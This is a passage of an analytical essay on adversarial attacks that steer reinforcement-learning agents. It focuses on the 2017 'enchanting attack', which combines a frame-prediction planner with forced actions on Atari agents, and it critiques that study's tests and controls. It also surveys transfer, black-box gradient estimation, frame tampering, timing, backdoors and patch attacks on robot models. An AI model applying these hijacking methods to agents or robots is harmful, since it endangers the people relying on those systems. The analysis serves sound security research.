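Suppose the plan in the corridor is R R L R R and the first perturbation fails. The agent goes left and is now at cell −1 with four moves to go. The rest of the old plan, R L R R, would take it only to cell +1. A new search from cell −1 finds R R R R, which reaches the target, +3, on the last move. But if the second perturbation also fails, the agent is at cell −2 with three moves left and can get no further than +1, so replanning can no longer make up for the failures.

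Replanning also limits the damage from bad predictions. *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Multi-Step, Multi-Task Fabric Manipulation* (2020), in which a robot smooths and folds cloth, uses the same 2,000 samples and 400 kept sequences, with ten rounds and a horizon of five. The robot replans at each step because the model's errors compound over time. Each new search starts from a real image, so the errors of the last search don't carry over. The new predictions can still be wrong, and a target 40 steps away is well beyond the five steps for which Oh and colleagues trained their network.

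Lin and colleagues don't say whether the horizon shrinks as the agent advances, although this affects how the attack behaves. They define the target as a state to reach after $H$ steps and measure success at that point, which suggests that the second search should look $H - 1$ steps ahead, the third $H - 2$, and so on. A 40-step attack would then require predicting 8.2 million frames. However, they describe each new search as another enchanting attack from the new state, and robot planners such as *V-JEPA 2* keep the horizon fixed. With a fixed horizon of 40, the total would be 16 million.

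The choice of horizon also affects whether the agent reaches the target state on time. In Pong, the ball keeps moving, so a plan that produces the right picture in 40 steps may be useless if the agent should have been there after 20. A fixed horizon also lets the planner put off progress. In the corridor, L R R R R is as good as R R R R L, because only the final cell counts. If the deadline gets closer with every step, the agent has to make up for the first move to the left. If the planner always looks five moves ahead, it can keep choosing plans that approach the target late and never get there.

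*Stuck in Place* (2026) examines planners that stall in this kind of loop. In the default setting it describes, the ranking puts about 51% of its weight on the last predicted frame and only about 3% on the frame the agent will reach next. Lin and colleagues' ranking puts all its weight on the last frame. With a fixed horizon, little would have prevented their attack from stalling, though this does not show that it did.

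It is also unclear whether each search starts from scratch. *Robustness via Retrying* found that successive searches can produce very different plans, so a robot might start pushing an object and then switch to grasping it. To prevent this, it drops the first action of the old plan and samples new plans close to the remaining actions. In an enchanting attack, this could keep the agent from turning back and forth between two equally good routes, and the search might need fewer rounds. But if a perturbation failed, the old plan would be a poor starting point.

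### What the planner needs to know about the victim

The planner needs no information about the victim's policy. A plan for reaching a given state in Pong is the same for a DQN agent as for an A3C agent, and only the perturbation that forces each action depends on the agent's network. Lin and colleagues say they trained the prediction model without any information from the agent.

Because of this separation, the ranking ignores how hard each action is to force. Two plans may end equally close to the target, one through actions that the agent would have taken anyway and the other through actions that it rates very low. The first would need smaller perturbations and would probably fail less often, but the planner ranks the two equally.

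The prediction model needs recorded games. Lin and colleagues call their training material unlabelled video, but the recordings must include the player's actions because the model takes them as input. They do not report how much they used. Lin, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of model in a later paper to help detect attacks, and trained it on a million frames per game, played by their own agents with 30% random actions. An attacker could record a different player instead, as long as the recordings cover the situations the plan will lead the victim through.

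## What did the 2017 experiments find, and how much do they prove?

Lin and colleagues tried the enchanting attack on five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Chopper Command. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colours. In Chopper Command, the player flies a helicopter that protects trucks from enemy aircraft. The researchers considered the collection balanced because trained agents play Pong better than humans but Ms. Pac-Man worse. For each game, they trained agents with both A3C and DQN.

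### How a trial worked

An experimenter who picks target states by hand might pick ones that suit the attack. Lin and colleagues avoided this by letting random play choose them. Each trial had four stages:

1. The agent plays normally for a while, and the program saves the game.
2. The program takes $H$ random actions and records the state they lead to. This is the target state.
3. The program restores the saved game, and the attacker tries to steer the agent to the target in $H$ steps.
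4. The program compares the final picture with the picture of the target state.

Lin and colleagues started their attacks at ten points, from the beginning of an episode to 90% of its average length. They used horizons of 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 steps. At the usual 15 decisions a second, 120 steps are eight seconds of play. If they ran each combination of five games, two algorithms, ten starting points and nine horizons once, they ran 900 attacks.

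In this procedure, the random actions form a route to the target, so an attack can't fail because the target was out of reach. Spreading the starting points over the episode keeps the result from depending on one phase of the game, such as the opening of Ms. Pac-Man, when the maze is still full of pellets. The last stage uses the picture that the game actually produced, so an attack doesn't count as a success if the prediction model wrongly shows the agent arriving.

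The target is certain to be reachable only if the restored game responds to the same actions in the same way. Some game software adds randomness, for example by varying how long it holds each action. The actions that led to the target the first time may then lead somewhere else. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* doesn't say whether its experiments had this kind of randomness.

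### Over 70% in three games

At horizons under 40, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of trials in Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the random enemies in these two games, which made the prediction model less accurate.

The paper plots the enchanting attack's success rates as curves, one per algorithm for each game, and gives no table of numbers. It says that the attack worked on both DQN and A3C agents, but doesn't compare how well it worked on each. For the strategically-timed attack, the paper reports that DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, with Pong as an exception, and suggests that stronger agents may be more robust. That result may not hold for steering.

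Only four of the nine horizons are under 40 steps: 1, 5, 10 and 20. A horizon of 1 hardly tests steering, since it requires only one forced action. That leaves 5, 10 and 20 steps for the main result, and 20 steps is 1.3 seconds of play. The 70% figure may also include the 40-step trials, because the paper's conclusion describes luring agents to target states "in 40 steps".

The abstract mentions none of these limits. Like the introduction, it gives the success rate as more than 70%, as if this applied to all five games and every horizon, so anyone who quotes the abstract will overstate the result.

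### A tolerance without a scale

An attack counted as successful if the final picture was close enough to the target picture. Lin and colleagues took the Euclidean distance between the two, divided it by a constant, and set the tolerance at 1:

$$\frac{\| s_g - s_{t+H} \|_2}{Z} \le 1$$

The paper says that the image resolution determines the constant, here called $Z$, but doesn't give its value. For an 84 by 84 picture, $Z$ could be 7,056, the number of pixels, or 84, its square root. The paper also doesn't state the brightness scale used for this comparison. How much the 70% means depends almost entirely on these two choices.

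It helps to convert the distance into a typical difference per pixel. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square difference, which is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. For two pictures of 7,056 pixels, the Euclidean distance is $84r$, so the test becomes

$$r \le \frac{Z}{84}$$

The typical difference may therefore be at most 1 if $Z$ is 84, and at most 84 if $Z$ is 7,056. What this means in practice depends on the brightness scale:

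| Brightness scale | $Z$ | Largest possible result | Which pictures pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 84 | 1 | all |
| 0 to 1 | 7,056 | 0.012 | all |
| 0 to 255 | 84 | 255 | typical difference up to 1 grey level |
| 0 to 255 | 7,056 | 3.04 | typical difference up to 84 grey levels |

The first two rows follow from the most literal reading of the paper. Lin and colleagues rescaled the agents' input to values from 0 to 1 and treated the image the agent observes as the state. On that scale, two pixels can't differ by more than 1, so every final picture would pass the test, even if the attacker did nothing. Since some attacks failed, the test must have used a different scale or a different kind of picture.

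Comparing all four stacked frames instead of one would hardly change this. With $Z$ at 84, an attack could then fail in principle, but only if the typical difference exceeded half the brightness range.

If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the same rule can be very strict or very loose. Suppose the ball in Pong covers two pixels and is 128 grey levels brighter than the background. If the ball is in different places in the target and final pictures, four pixels differ and the distance is 256. Dividing by 84 gives 3.0, so the attack fails even if everything else matches. A single pixel that is wrong by 85 grey levels would be enough to make the attack fail.

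Dividing the same distance by 7,056 gives 0.036, which is well within the tolerance. For an attack to fail this version of the test, about 3,040 pixels, or 43% of the screen, would have to be wrong by 128 grey levels. The attack would count as a success even if the paddle were at the wrong end and the ball were missing.

Neither version fits the reported results well. Two pictures from the same game share most of their background, so nearly every attack should have met the loose version, including those in Seaquest and Chopper Command. The strict version requires an almost perfect copy of the target picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts would have to be in the same places and the same pellets gone. Matching the target this closely after 20 steps in more than 70% of trials would be remarkable for a planner that relies on imperfect predictions.

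The problem remains with full-colour screens of 210 by 160 pixels, which have 33,600 pixels with three colour values each. On the 0 to 255 scale, the allowed difference is about 0.6 levels per value if $Z$ is the square root of the number of pixels, and about 106 levels if $Z$ is the number of pixels.

Reading the code that ran the test would settle the matter. Lin and colleagues wrote that they would release their implementation, but no public copy of the enchanting attack seems to exist. They did publish code for their second 2017 paper, on detecting attacks. The code's documentation lists a defence and three ways of perturbing single observations, but no planner and no test for reaching a target state. An independent toolbox by the programmer davide97l, *Reinforcement Learning Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, includes the uniform and strategically-timed attacks but not the enchanting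 attack.

A success rate of 70% is strong evidence that the attacker controlled where the agent went if the test was strict, but almost no evidence if the test was loose.

### No comparison with an agent left alone

Even with a known tolerance, the success rate would be hard to interpret, because an agent can end up near the target without interference. An experimenter could measure how often this happens by restoring the saved game, letting the agent play undisturbed for $H$ steps and applying the same test. Lin and colleagues report no such control.

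For a horizon of 1 in Pong, the control would show that an attack that did nothing succeeds in roughly 33% of trials, even under the strictest test. During a rally, the six actions have only three different effects, because the fire button makes no difference. Whatever the undisturbed agent does, the random action that produced the target therefore has the same effect one time in three.

The corridor from the planning example gives a rough idea of how often an undisturbed agent would reach the target by chance at longer horizons. Suppose one random walker sets the target and a second stands in for the undisturbed agent. The probability that both are in the same cell is 24.6% after five steps, 12.5% after 20, and about 5% after 120. If the test also accepts a final position two cells away, the probability after 20 steps rises to 36%.

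A trained agent doesn't wander at random, so these numbers don't predict how often it would succeed by accident. They do show that the rate of accidental success can be substantial and can fall as the horizon grows. A working attack that gets harder with distance would also succeed less often at longer horizons, so the shape of the curves can't show whether the attack or chance explains the results.

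Accidental success is particularly likely from one of the ten starting points, the beginning of the episode. If a game opens with a short pause during which the joystick does nothing, all short action sequences lead to the same state, so the attack can't fail.

A second useful control is to add random noise to the agent's input. This would show whether the agent reaches the target because the attacker forced the right actions, or because any disturbance makes it behave more like the random player that set the target. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since an agent that keeps taking arbitrary actions because its input is corrupted could come closer to a randomly produced target than an agent that plays well.

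A more recent paper, *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), includes such controls. It attacks the planner LeWorldModel by slightly altering the goal image, which shows the state the planner is meant to reach. In the main task, an agent pushes a block into position. The paper compares the attack with random noise of the same size and with an attack designed only to disturb the planner's internal representation of the image as much as possible. These comparisons test whether the attack steers the planner to a chosen goal or merely confuses it.

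### Which steps needed forcing

A successful trial doesn't show how much the attacker had to do, because the agent would have taken some of the planned actions anyway, and these require no perturbation. If a planned action in Pong is equally likely to mean up, down or stay, it matches the agent's own choice a third of the time, so about seven steps of a 20-step attack would need no forcing. Lin and colleagues don't report how many steps they had to force, how often the agent took the target action, or how large the perturbations were on average.

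Single actions are not always easy to force. davide97l tested targeted attacks on agents trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, in seven Atari games. The Carlini and Wagner method produced the target action for 72% of observations in Pong, 47% in Qbert, 40% in Seaquest and 34% in Ms. Pac-Man. A method that takes repeated gradient steps, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, reached 99% in Pong but only 35% in Ms. Pac-Man.

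Both methods ran for only 100 iterations, far fewer than Carlini and Wagner used in their tests. The agents were also a different kind, so Lin and colleagues may well have had much higher success rates at each step. But if their rate in Pong was only 72% per step, the chance of forcing 20 actions in a row would be about 0.14%. Replanning and duplicate actions could make up for some of the failures, but hardly enough to raise 0.14% to 70% under a strict test.

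A log of the forced actions would help check the main result. If the agent nearly always took the target action and ended in the target state, the attack worked as intended. If it often took a different action and the trial still counted as a success, the tolerance was probably too generous or the target state was too easy to reach.

### Ten trials for each point

Lin and colleagues report success rates but don't say how many trials they ran. Their description suggests ten trials for each combination of game, algorithm and horizon, one from each starting point. They give no error bars.

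With ten trials, the uncertainty is large. If 7 of 10 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 40% to 89% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples. "More than 70%" would require at least 8 successes in 10, for which the interval is about 49% to 94%. Estimating a 70% success rate to within plus or minus five percentage points would take about 320 trials.

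Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Suppose 8 of 10 attacks succeed in one game and 5 of 10 in another. If the true success rates were equal, Fisher's exact test gives about a 35% chance of a difference at least this large. A gap of this size at a single horizon therefore couldn't show that one game is harder to attack than another, or that A3C resists attacks better than DQN.

Combining horizons narrows the interval somewhat. The four horizons under 40 give 40 trials for each game and algorithm, and 28 successes out of 40 would have an interval of about 55% to 82%. This interval assumes that the trials are independent, but they aren't quite, because all four horizons share the same ten starting points. If the ball is far from the paddle at one of those points, several of the targets may be easier to reach from there.

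Two agents trained with the same algorithm can also end up with different weights and weaknesses, and running more trials with one agent can't reveal that variation. Lin and colleagues don't say how many agents they trained for each game and algorithm. If they trained only one, the curves describe that agent, and a second training run could have produced different curves.

### What pixel distance misses

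The attack chooses its plans by pixel distance, and the test also measures success by pixel distance. An attack could therefore score well without bringing the agent to the situation the attacker wants.

Pong shows the problem most clearly. A picture with the ball just in front of the agent's paddle may differ by only four pixels from one with the ball just behind it, but in the first the rally continues, and in the second the agent has lost the point.

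*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) tested how well a Pong agent plays when it receives reconstructed pictures instead of the real screen. The pictures came from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. When trained to reduce the ordinary pixel error, this network mostly ignored the ball. The agent scored much lower with its pictures than with those from a network trained to give extra weight to the parts of the screen that influence the agent's decisions.

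The prediction model used in the attack has a similar weakness. Oh and colleagues compared it with their version that receives no actions. Over 100 steps, the two had similar squared errors in four of their five games, because the player's character takes up only a small part of the screen. But a DQN playing on the predicted pictures instead of the real ones scored much better with the model that received the actions, so the difference in pixel error gave little indication of how useful the pictures were for playing.

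Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert are among those four games. If the player's actions change the picture so little, final pictures may look similar wherever the agent goes, which would make a test based on pixel distance easier to pass. The exception was Seaquest, where leaving out the actions clearly increased the error. It is also one of the two games in which the enchanting attack did worse.

This suggests another explanation for the pattern Lin and colleagues found. The success rates may partly reflect how much a player's actions change the screen, not only how well the attacker steered the agent. The evidence is thin, because the two papers have only three games in common, and a small gap between two prediction errors does not directly measure how similar the final pictures are. A control with undisturbed agents would test this explanation directly.

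Pixel distance can also penalise differences that don't matter to the attacker. An attacker who wants Ms. Pac-Man trapped between two ghosts, for example, needn't care which pellets are left. But the missing pellets in the target image show the route that random play took to get there, as do the coloured cubes in Qbert. If the agent reaches the right place by a different route, the screen may still differ from the target image.

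There are better ways to measure success. In an Atari game, the console's memory holds the objects' positions, so an experimenter can check how far the paddle is from its target and whether the ball is where it should be. *Spoofing the Latent State* similarly checks positions in its block-pushing task, using a separate network trained on clean pictures to locate the agent and the block. The attack never uses this network, so it can't exploit the network's weaknesses. The median error for the block's position is 1.2 pixels. An altered image counts as a success if the network's estimate of the block's position is closer to the attacker's chosen position than to the true one. For complete runs, the paper uses the simulator's criterion for success.

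Prediction models still have trouble with small objects. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined the models of five agents that learn partly from simulated play. It froze each model and had the same outside controller, trained on the real game, play Pong inside it. The simulated games had errors in whether the ball was visible, how it moved and how the game responded to actions, and these kinds of error recurred across the models. An attacker who planned with such a model could choose a route to a picture that matches the target except for the ball, and this mismatch would barely change the pixel distance.

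### Targets that were close and harmless

Random play produces targets an agent can reach, but most are probably close to the start, because random moves tend to cancel out. In the corridor, an agent is typically about 4.5 cells from the start after 20 random steps and about 11 cells away after 120. If it walked in one direction, it would cover 20 and 120 cells. A horizon of 120 steps therefore gives the attacker a lot of time to reach a target that may be only a few steps away.

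Something similar happens in Atari games. Oh and colleagues tracked an agent exploring at random in Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Over 2,500 steps, the agent stayed near the bottom of the screen, and it took 460,000 steps to earn its first reward for reaching the other side. An agent that chose actions leading to unfamiliar pictures got there in 86 steps. Oh and colleagues found a similar contrast in Ms. Pac-Man, one of the games in the enchanting experiments.

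Targets far from the starting point, such as the opposite corner of the maze, were therefore probably rare in the tests. Reaching such a target takes a long run of coordinated actions, and a few failures along the way could make it unreachable. The long-horizon results provide little evidence about these cases.

Random targets also don't show whether an attacker can lead an agent into danger. Lin and colleagues describe their targets as "maliciously defined", but they were random and may be harmless, such as Ms. Pac-Man in an empty corridor or the Pong paddle in the middle of the screen. Some may have been harmful by chance, for example if random play had just cost the player a life, but the paper doesn't report how many.

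Dangerous targets could be harder to reach than harmless ones. A trained agent has learned to avoid losing lives, so it may rate the last few actions before a disaster very low, and the attacker would need larger perturbations to force them. But some disasters don't require steering the agent to an exact state. In Pong, the agent loses a point whenever the paddle is too far from the ball to return it. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger.

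A more direct test would keep the random targets and add a second set, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The rule could be that the agent loses a life within the next ten steps, or that the paddle is at least half a screen away from the ball when the ball arrives. To make sure these targets are reachable, the experimenter could run many random action sequences from each saved game and keep those that meet the rule. This would preserve the main strength of the 2017 design and test the attack's intended purpose.

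### Why Seaquest and Chopper Command were harder

Lin and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the weaker results. New objects in Seaquest seem to enter at random from the left or the right. Oh and colleagues' model drew these objects with realistic shapes and movements, but they didn't necessarily match the ones in the real game. A planner that relies on these predictions may therefore choose the wrong route.

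But the enemies could lower the success rate even if the planner chose the right route. The test compares whole pictures, so an attacker may bring the submarine exactly where it should be and still fail because an enemy fish is on the other side of the screen. Better prediction wouldn't help if the enemies are truly random.

The enemies may not be random. One reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues doubted that the objects are random, while agreeing that they certainly look it. The enemies may instead depend on something in the console's memory that the screen doesn't show. In that case, the model can't predict them from the last four pictures, but a restored game could produce the same enemies again, as long as the agent's actions don't affect when and where they appear.

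The number of actions is another possible cause. Seaquest and Chopper Command use all 18 joystick actions, while Pong and Qbert have six and Ms. Pac-Man has nine. More actions make it harder to find a plan, because the planner samples the same number of sequences in every game. They also give the network more wrong actions to choose from when a perturbation fails. The two games with random enemies are also the two with the most actions, so the reported results can't separate these causes.

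Two further experiments could have done so. In the first, the program would carry out the planned actions directly, without going through the agent. If the success rate stayed low, the problem would lie in the planner or the test, and if it rose sharply, the problem would lie in the perturbations. In the second, the planner would use the game emulator itself instead of the prediction model. Its predictions would then be perfect, provided the game always responds to the same actions in the same way, and the result would show how much the model's errors had lowered the success rate. Lin and colleagues already used the emulator to save and restore games, so it was available.

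Another reviewer of Oh and colleagues had suggested the second kind of check for their model, which they had already run. They used the model's predictions to help a DQN explore by picking actions that would lead to unfamiliar pictures. In Seaquest, the agents scored 13,265 on average with the prediction model and 13,002 with the emulator, so the model's errors didn't visibly lower the score. But this method uses predictions only one step ahead. An enchanting attack with a horizon of 20 has to predict where the enemies will be more than a second later, including some that haven't yet appeared on the screen.

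Lin and colleagues planned to improve the prediction model to raise the success rate in more complicated games. That would be the right fix if inaccurate predictions were the main cause of the failures. If the main cause was the number of actions, the attack would need a better search or more reliable perturbations. If it was the test, many of the failures would remain even with a more accurate model.

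## What must the attacker know and control?

The 2017 experiments favoured the attacker in almost every respect. Lin and colleagues computed each perturbation from the victim's weights and could add it directly to the network's input at every step. Random play had already reached every target state, and the emulator was paused while the planner searched. Outside an experiment, an attacker may lack some or all of these advantages.

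### The policy's gradients

An attacker without the victim's weights can train a substitute policy, compute a perturbation for the substitute, and apply that perturbation to the victim. If it still works, researchers say the perturbation transfers.

Huang and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed for one policy also work against another in four Atari games. For each game and training algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. In the easier test, the attacker knew the victim's network design and training algorithm but not its starting weights. In the harder test, the attacker computed the perturbations on a policy trained with a different algorithm. The perturbations did less damage when the attacker knew less, but in most games even the harder test cut scores significantly. Perturbations that changed a few pixels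 by a large amount lost little of their effect across algorithms. This may be because they can add something any policy for the game has to react to, such as the fake ball in Pong.

These tests measured only lost reward. An attacker who wants to lower the reward can use almost any wrong action, but an enchanting attack needs a particular one, which is much harder to transfer between networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the difference on five image classifiers with a thousand labels in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. When they aimed only to cause an error, the networks they had not attacked still labelled 5% to 39% of the pictures correctly. When they aimed for a chosen label, those networks gave that label for 0% to 4% of the pictures.

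The reason is how the networks divide the space of possible images. Each network gives the right label within a region around the original picture. Liu and colleagues plotted the edge of this region for all five networks and found that the edges lie close together, so a change that takes the picture out of one network's region usually takes it out of the others' too. Beyond the edge, the networks give different wrong labels. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) gives the same explanation.

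Attacking several networks at once makes a chosen label more likely to transfer to another network. When Liu and colleagues computed each picture for four networks together, a fifth network gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time. But these pictures differed from the originals by about 30 grey levels per pixel (root mean square), while the goal in the enchanting attack was less than 1.8. Transfer of a chosen label is still unreliable. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), the best of three methods put the chosen label among an unseen network's top five guesses about 30% of the time.

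An Atari agent has far fewer outputs. In a Pong rally, the six actions have only three effects, so a perturbation that arbitrarily changes the paddle's movement produces the intended movement half the time. With 18 distinct actions, an arbitrary change would produce the intended action about one time in 17. Neither rate is high enough to steer an agent over 20 steps.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, placed a computed patch in a simulated robot's camera image to make the robot carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The patch succeeded in 72.8% of runs on the model they had computed it for, but in 12% on a variant of that model that skips the written reasoning and also receives readings of the robot's own position.

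An attacker can also estimate the victim's gradient without relying on transfer, by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the scores change. Each pixel takes two queries, one brighter and one darker, so a single 84 by 84 frame takes 14,112. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to between about 1,000 and 6,000 by starting with randomly chosen pixels and then testing only the neighbours of those that mattered. They still classed the method as too slow for real time, and the attacker must be able to query the victim thousands of times about one frame before the victim acts.

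*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) queries the victim only during training. It used 800,000 queries to train a network that produces the perturbations. In five simulated robot tasks, the attack tried to push one part of the agent's action, such as the force at one joint, into a chosen tenth of its range. It succeeded on 91% to 99% of steps, compared with 37% to 77% for a standard gradient attack with full access. The paper does not report how often an undisturbed agent's action falls in that tenth. The target also stayed the same, whereas an enchanting attack may need a different action at every step.

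An attacker may not need to query the victim. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker learns a substitute for the victim from recorded demonstrations, which need not show the victim itself. An attacker can therefore influence an agent without white-box access, but the best evidence that an attacker can force any action it chooses at each step still comes from white-box attacks.

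### The power to rewrite every frame

The attacker has to alter each observation after the camera or game produces it and before the policy uses it. Xiao and colleagues describe how malicious software could change the images in the program that processes them or in the simulator that draws them, and how an attacker could alter images while a robot sends them to a separate computer. If a frame reaches the policy unaltered, the agent chooses its own action, which may not be the one the attacker's plan requires.

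An attacker who perturbs all four stacked frames must also change the three that the agent has already stored in memory. Tekgul and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because an attacker who can write to the agent's memory can ruin its performance without adversarial examples.

Their objection applies to much of the threat model. Someone who controls every frame could simply show the agent a different picture. Small perturbations give the attacker an advantage only if a person or program is checking the images and would notice a cruder change.

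Later attacks need less control over the frames. Tekgul and colleagues computed universal perturbations, fixed patterns that work on almost any frame. One version adds the same pattern to every new frame, so the agent stores frames that are already altered. These patterns only lower the agent's score. Tekgul and colleagues also describe an attack by Hussenot and colleagues that prepares a separate pattern for each action. With six actions, the attacker would need six patterns and could switch between them as the plan requires.

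Ye and colleagues use a single pattern for the whole run, even though the robot has to carry out a long series of different movements. One pattern is enough because the robot can already perform the attacker's task. The pattern makes the robot act as if the user had asked for that task, and the robot's own policy produces the movements. The attacker can't rely on this if no trained task leads to the state they want. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by comparison, a patch in the scene pushes the robot towards one target action whenever the patch is visible, but repeating one action rarely leads to a chosen place.

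### A target within reach

If no sequence of $H$ actions leads to the target, perfect control over the agent won't help. In the corridor from the planning example, five moves always leave the agent on an odd-numbered cell, so it can never finish on cell +4. The planner would still return a plan that ends on +3 or +5, because it picks whichever sequence it found that ends closest to the target. The attacker might not learn until the end that the target was unreachable.

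Some states become unreachable during play. If the target picture shows a pellet that Ms. Pac-Man has already eaten, the agent can't match it, at least until the maze refills. With a longer horizon, the agent can reach more places, but such changes have more time to happen and the attacker must predict further ahead.

The attacker may also be unable to steer the agent to a state that is reachable in the game, because every route to it includes an action that a small perturbation can't force. With robots, the attacker is often limited by what the policy has learned to do. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes targeted control over a long series of movements as substantially harder than disruption, because the attacker has to keep precise control throughout. It uses a backdoor, in which the attacker trains the model in advance to perform chosen movements when it receives a secret signal. This can teach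 the model movements it couldn't otherwise perform, but the attacker has to tamper with its training.

### An accurate predictor

When the predictor is wrong, the attacker may make the agent take every planned action and still bring it to the wrong state. A better predictor can fix this only if the future is predictable.

If a game chooses between two sides with equal probability each time an enemy enters, no network can predict the side beforehand. When the target picture includes three such enemies, each on a particular side, even a perfect attacker succeeds only one time in eight.

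Replanning can correct for some kinds of randomness that prediction can't remove. Suppose the game holds each action for two, three or four frames, with equal probability, and a paddle moves one pixel per frame. After 20 moves up, it has travelled 60 pixels on average, but the actual distance is typically off by about 3.7 pixels. An attacker with a fixed plan can't correct that error, but one who replans sees the paddle's true position after every move and can stop it within a pixel or two of the target. This only works if the random event happens early enough to leave time for a correction.

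Newer prediction models, now usually called world models, still lose accuracy the further ahead they predict. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which the gap between predicted and actual reward grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the error per step. *SmallWorlds* (2025) measured exponential error growth in one model, which predicts each state only from the one before, and much slower growth in three others. In *Nano World Models* (2026), a model of the shooting game Counter-Strike preserved the scene's layout and the camera's movement over 50 frames, but details such as the weapon's appearance gradually drifted.

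Some recent models remain usable beyond the 40 steps at which the 2017 results weakened. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed recorded robot actions for 100 steps inside three models. The one trained with the paper's own method, which aims to reduce accumulating errors, kept image details that the other two lost. This visual comparison shows that the model can follow recorded actions, but not that a planner could use it to find a route. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still describes long predictions without new observations as fragile, partly because the same situation can lead to different futures and the model can't observe everything that matters.

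A stronger world model may save the attacker effort without making the attack more effective. In *SEBA*, removing the world model left the attack about as strong but raised the number of real-environment interactions needed for training from 160,000 to 800,000. That model predicted only four steps ahead, so the result may not apply to an attack that plans 40 steps. Ye and colleagues run the robot in a simulator instead of using a learned predictor. An attacker who can practise in the victim's environment, or in a good copy of it, therefore needs a world model much less than one who can't.

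### Enough time between two decisions

An attacker has at most the 67 milliseconds between two of an Atari agent's decisions, and less than 17 if it has to alter every frame, at 60 frames a second. Tekgul and colleagues subtracted the time the agent itself needs to respond, which left about 16 milliseconds in Pong, and timed several attacks on an ordinary workstation:

| Method | Preparation | Time during play |
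|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | none | 1.3 to 2.1 ms per perturbation |
| One pattern computed anew in each episode | none | 5.3 to 7.2 s per episode |
| Universal pattern computed in advance | 5 to 138 s | 0.027 ms per use |

All of these attacks only lower the score. The enchanting attack uses Carlini and Wagner's method, which is much slower and which Xiao and colleagues class as too slow for real time. By a rough estimate, if each of the method's 1,000 steps took as long as the quickest fast gradient sign perturbation, a single search would take 1.3 seconds, during which the agent would make about 20 decisions.

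The planner needs even more computation. At a horizon of 40, it predicts 400,000 frames for each decision, so it would have to predict six million a second to keep up with the game. In the *LeWAM* measurements, which used other tasks, a similar search ran at about a ninth of the speed an Atari attack needs. The gradient-based planner in the same comparison would be fast enough if it worked as well over 40 steps of an Atari game.

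An attacker that plans slowly can pause the game if it controls the emulator, but it can't pause a car or a robot arm. It could also keep following an old plan while it computes the next one. If a search takes ten steps, the new plan has to start from where the attacker predicts the agent will be ten steps later, and the attacker can't correct any failure in the meantime.

The attacker can instead compute the perturbation beforehand and apply it without further computation. For one robot model, Ye and colleagues' attack took about 89 minutes per task to compute on a single data-centre GPU, including 39 minutes of simulated robot runs. Each perturbation is specific to one model and one pair of tasks, but it can still work after some changes to the scene. Across five models, the attack succeeded in 85.2% of runs in the layouts used to compute it and 75.9% of runs in new layouts.

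### How failures add up

Each weakness in the attack lowers the chance that the agent takes the action the attacker wants at a given step. If that chance is $p$ at every step, the steps are independent and no mistake can be undone, then all $H$ steps succeed with probability $p^H$. Over 40 steps, this probability is 67% for $p = 0.99$ but only 1.5% for $p = 0.90$.

These figures are too pessimistic when the attacker can undo mistakes. Suppose the agent has 40 moves in a long corridor, the target lies to the right, and every failure sends the agent one cell to the left instead. If all the other moves go right, the agent finishes $40 - 2F$ cells to the right after $F$ failures, so the attacker can still reach a target 20 cells away despite ten failures. A fixed plan to finish on that cell would include ten moves to the left, and an attacker who replans can replace one of these with a move to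 the right after each failure.

| Distance to target | Failures allowed | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.95$ | $p = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cells | 0 | 67% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 36 cells | 2 | 99% | 68% | 22% |
| 30 cells | 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 79% |
| 20 cells | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The table gives the chance that, after 40 moves, the agent has advanced at least as far as the target cell and has therefore passed through it. Even a little spare time can make an unreliable attack reliable. At $p = 0.90$, moving the target from 40 cells away to 30 raises the chance of success from 1.5% to 79%.

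Spare time doesn't help the attacker after a mistake that can't be corrected. A wrong turn may lead Ms. Pac-Man into a ghost, or the Pong paddle may touch a ball that the attacker wanted it to miss. If five of the 40 steps allow no correction, the chance of getting through all five at $p = 0.90$ is 59%, however easily the attacker can correct mistakes in the rest. If none of the 40 steps allows correction, the chance is 1.5% again. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends more on the number of steps that allow no correction than on the length of the attack.

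The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. A perturbation that fails to change a DQN's action as intended in one situation will probably fail again when the same situation returns. The agent could then get stuck at one point on the route, even if the attacker succeeds at 90% of steps on average. The planner would have to route around that point, but it doesn't account for which actions are hard to force.

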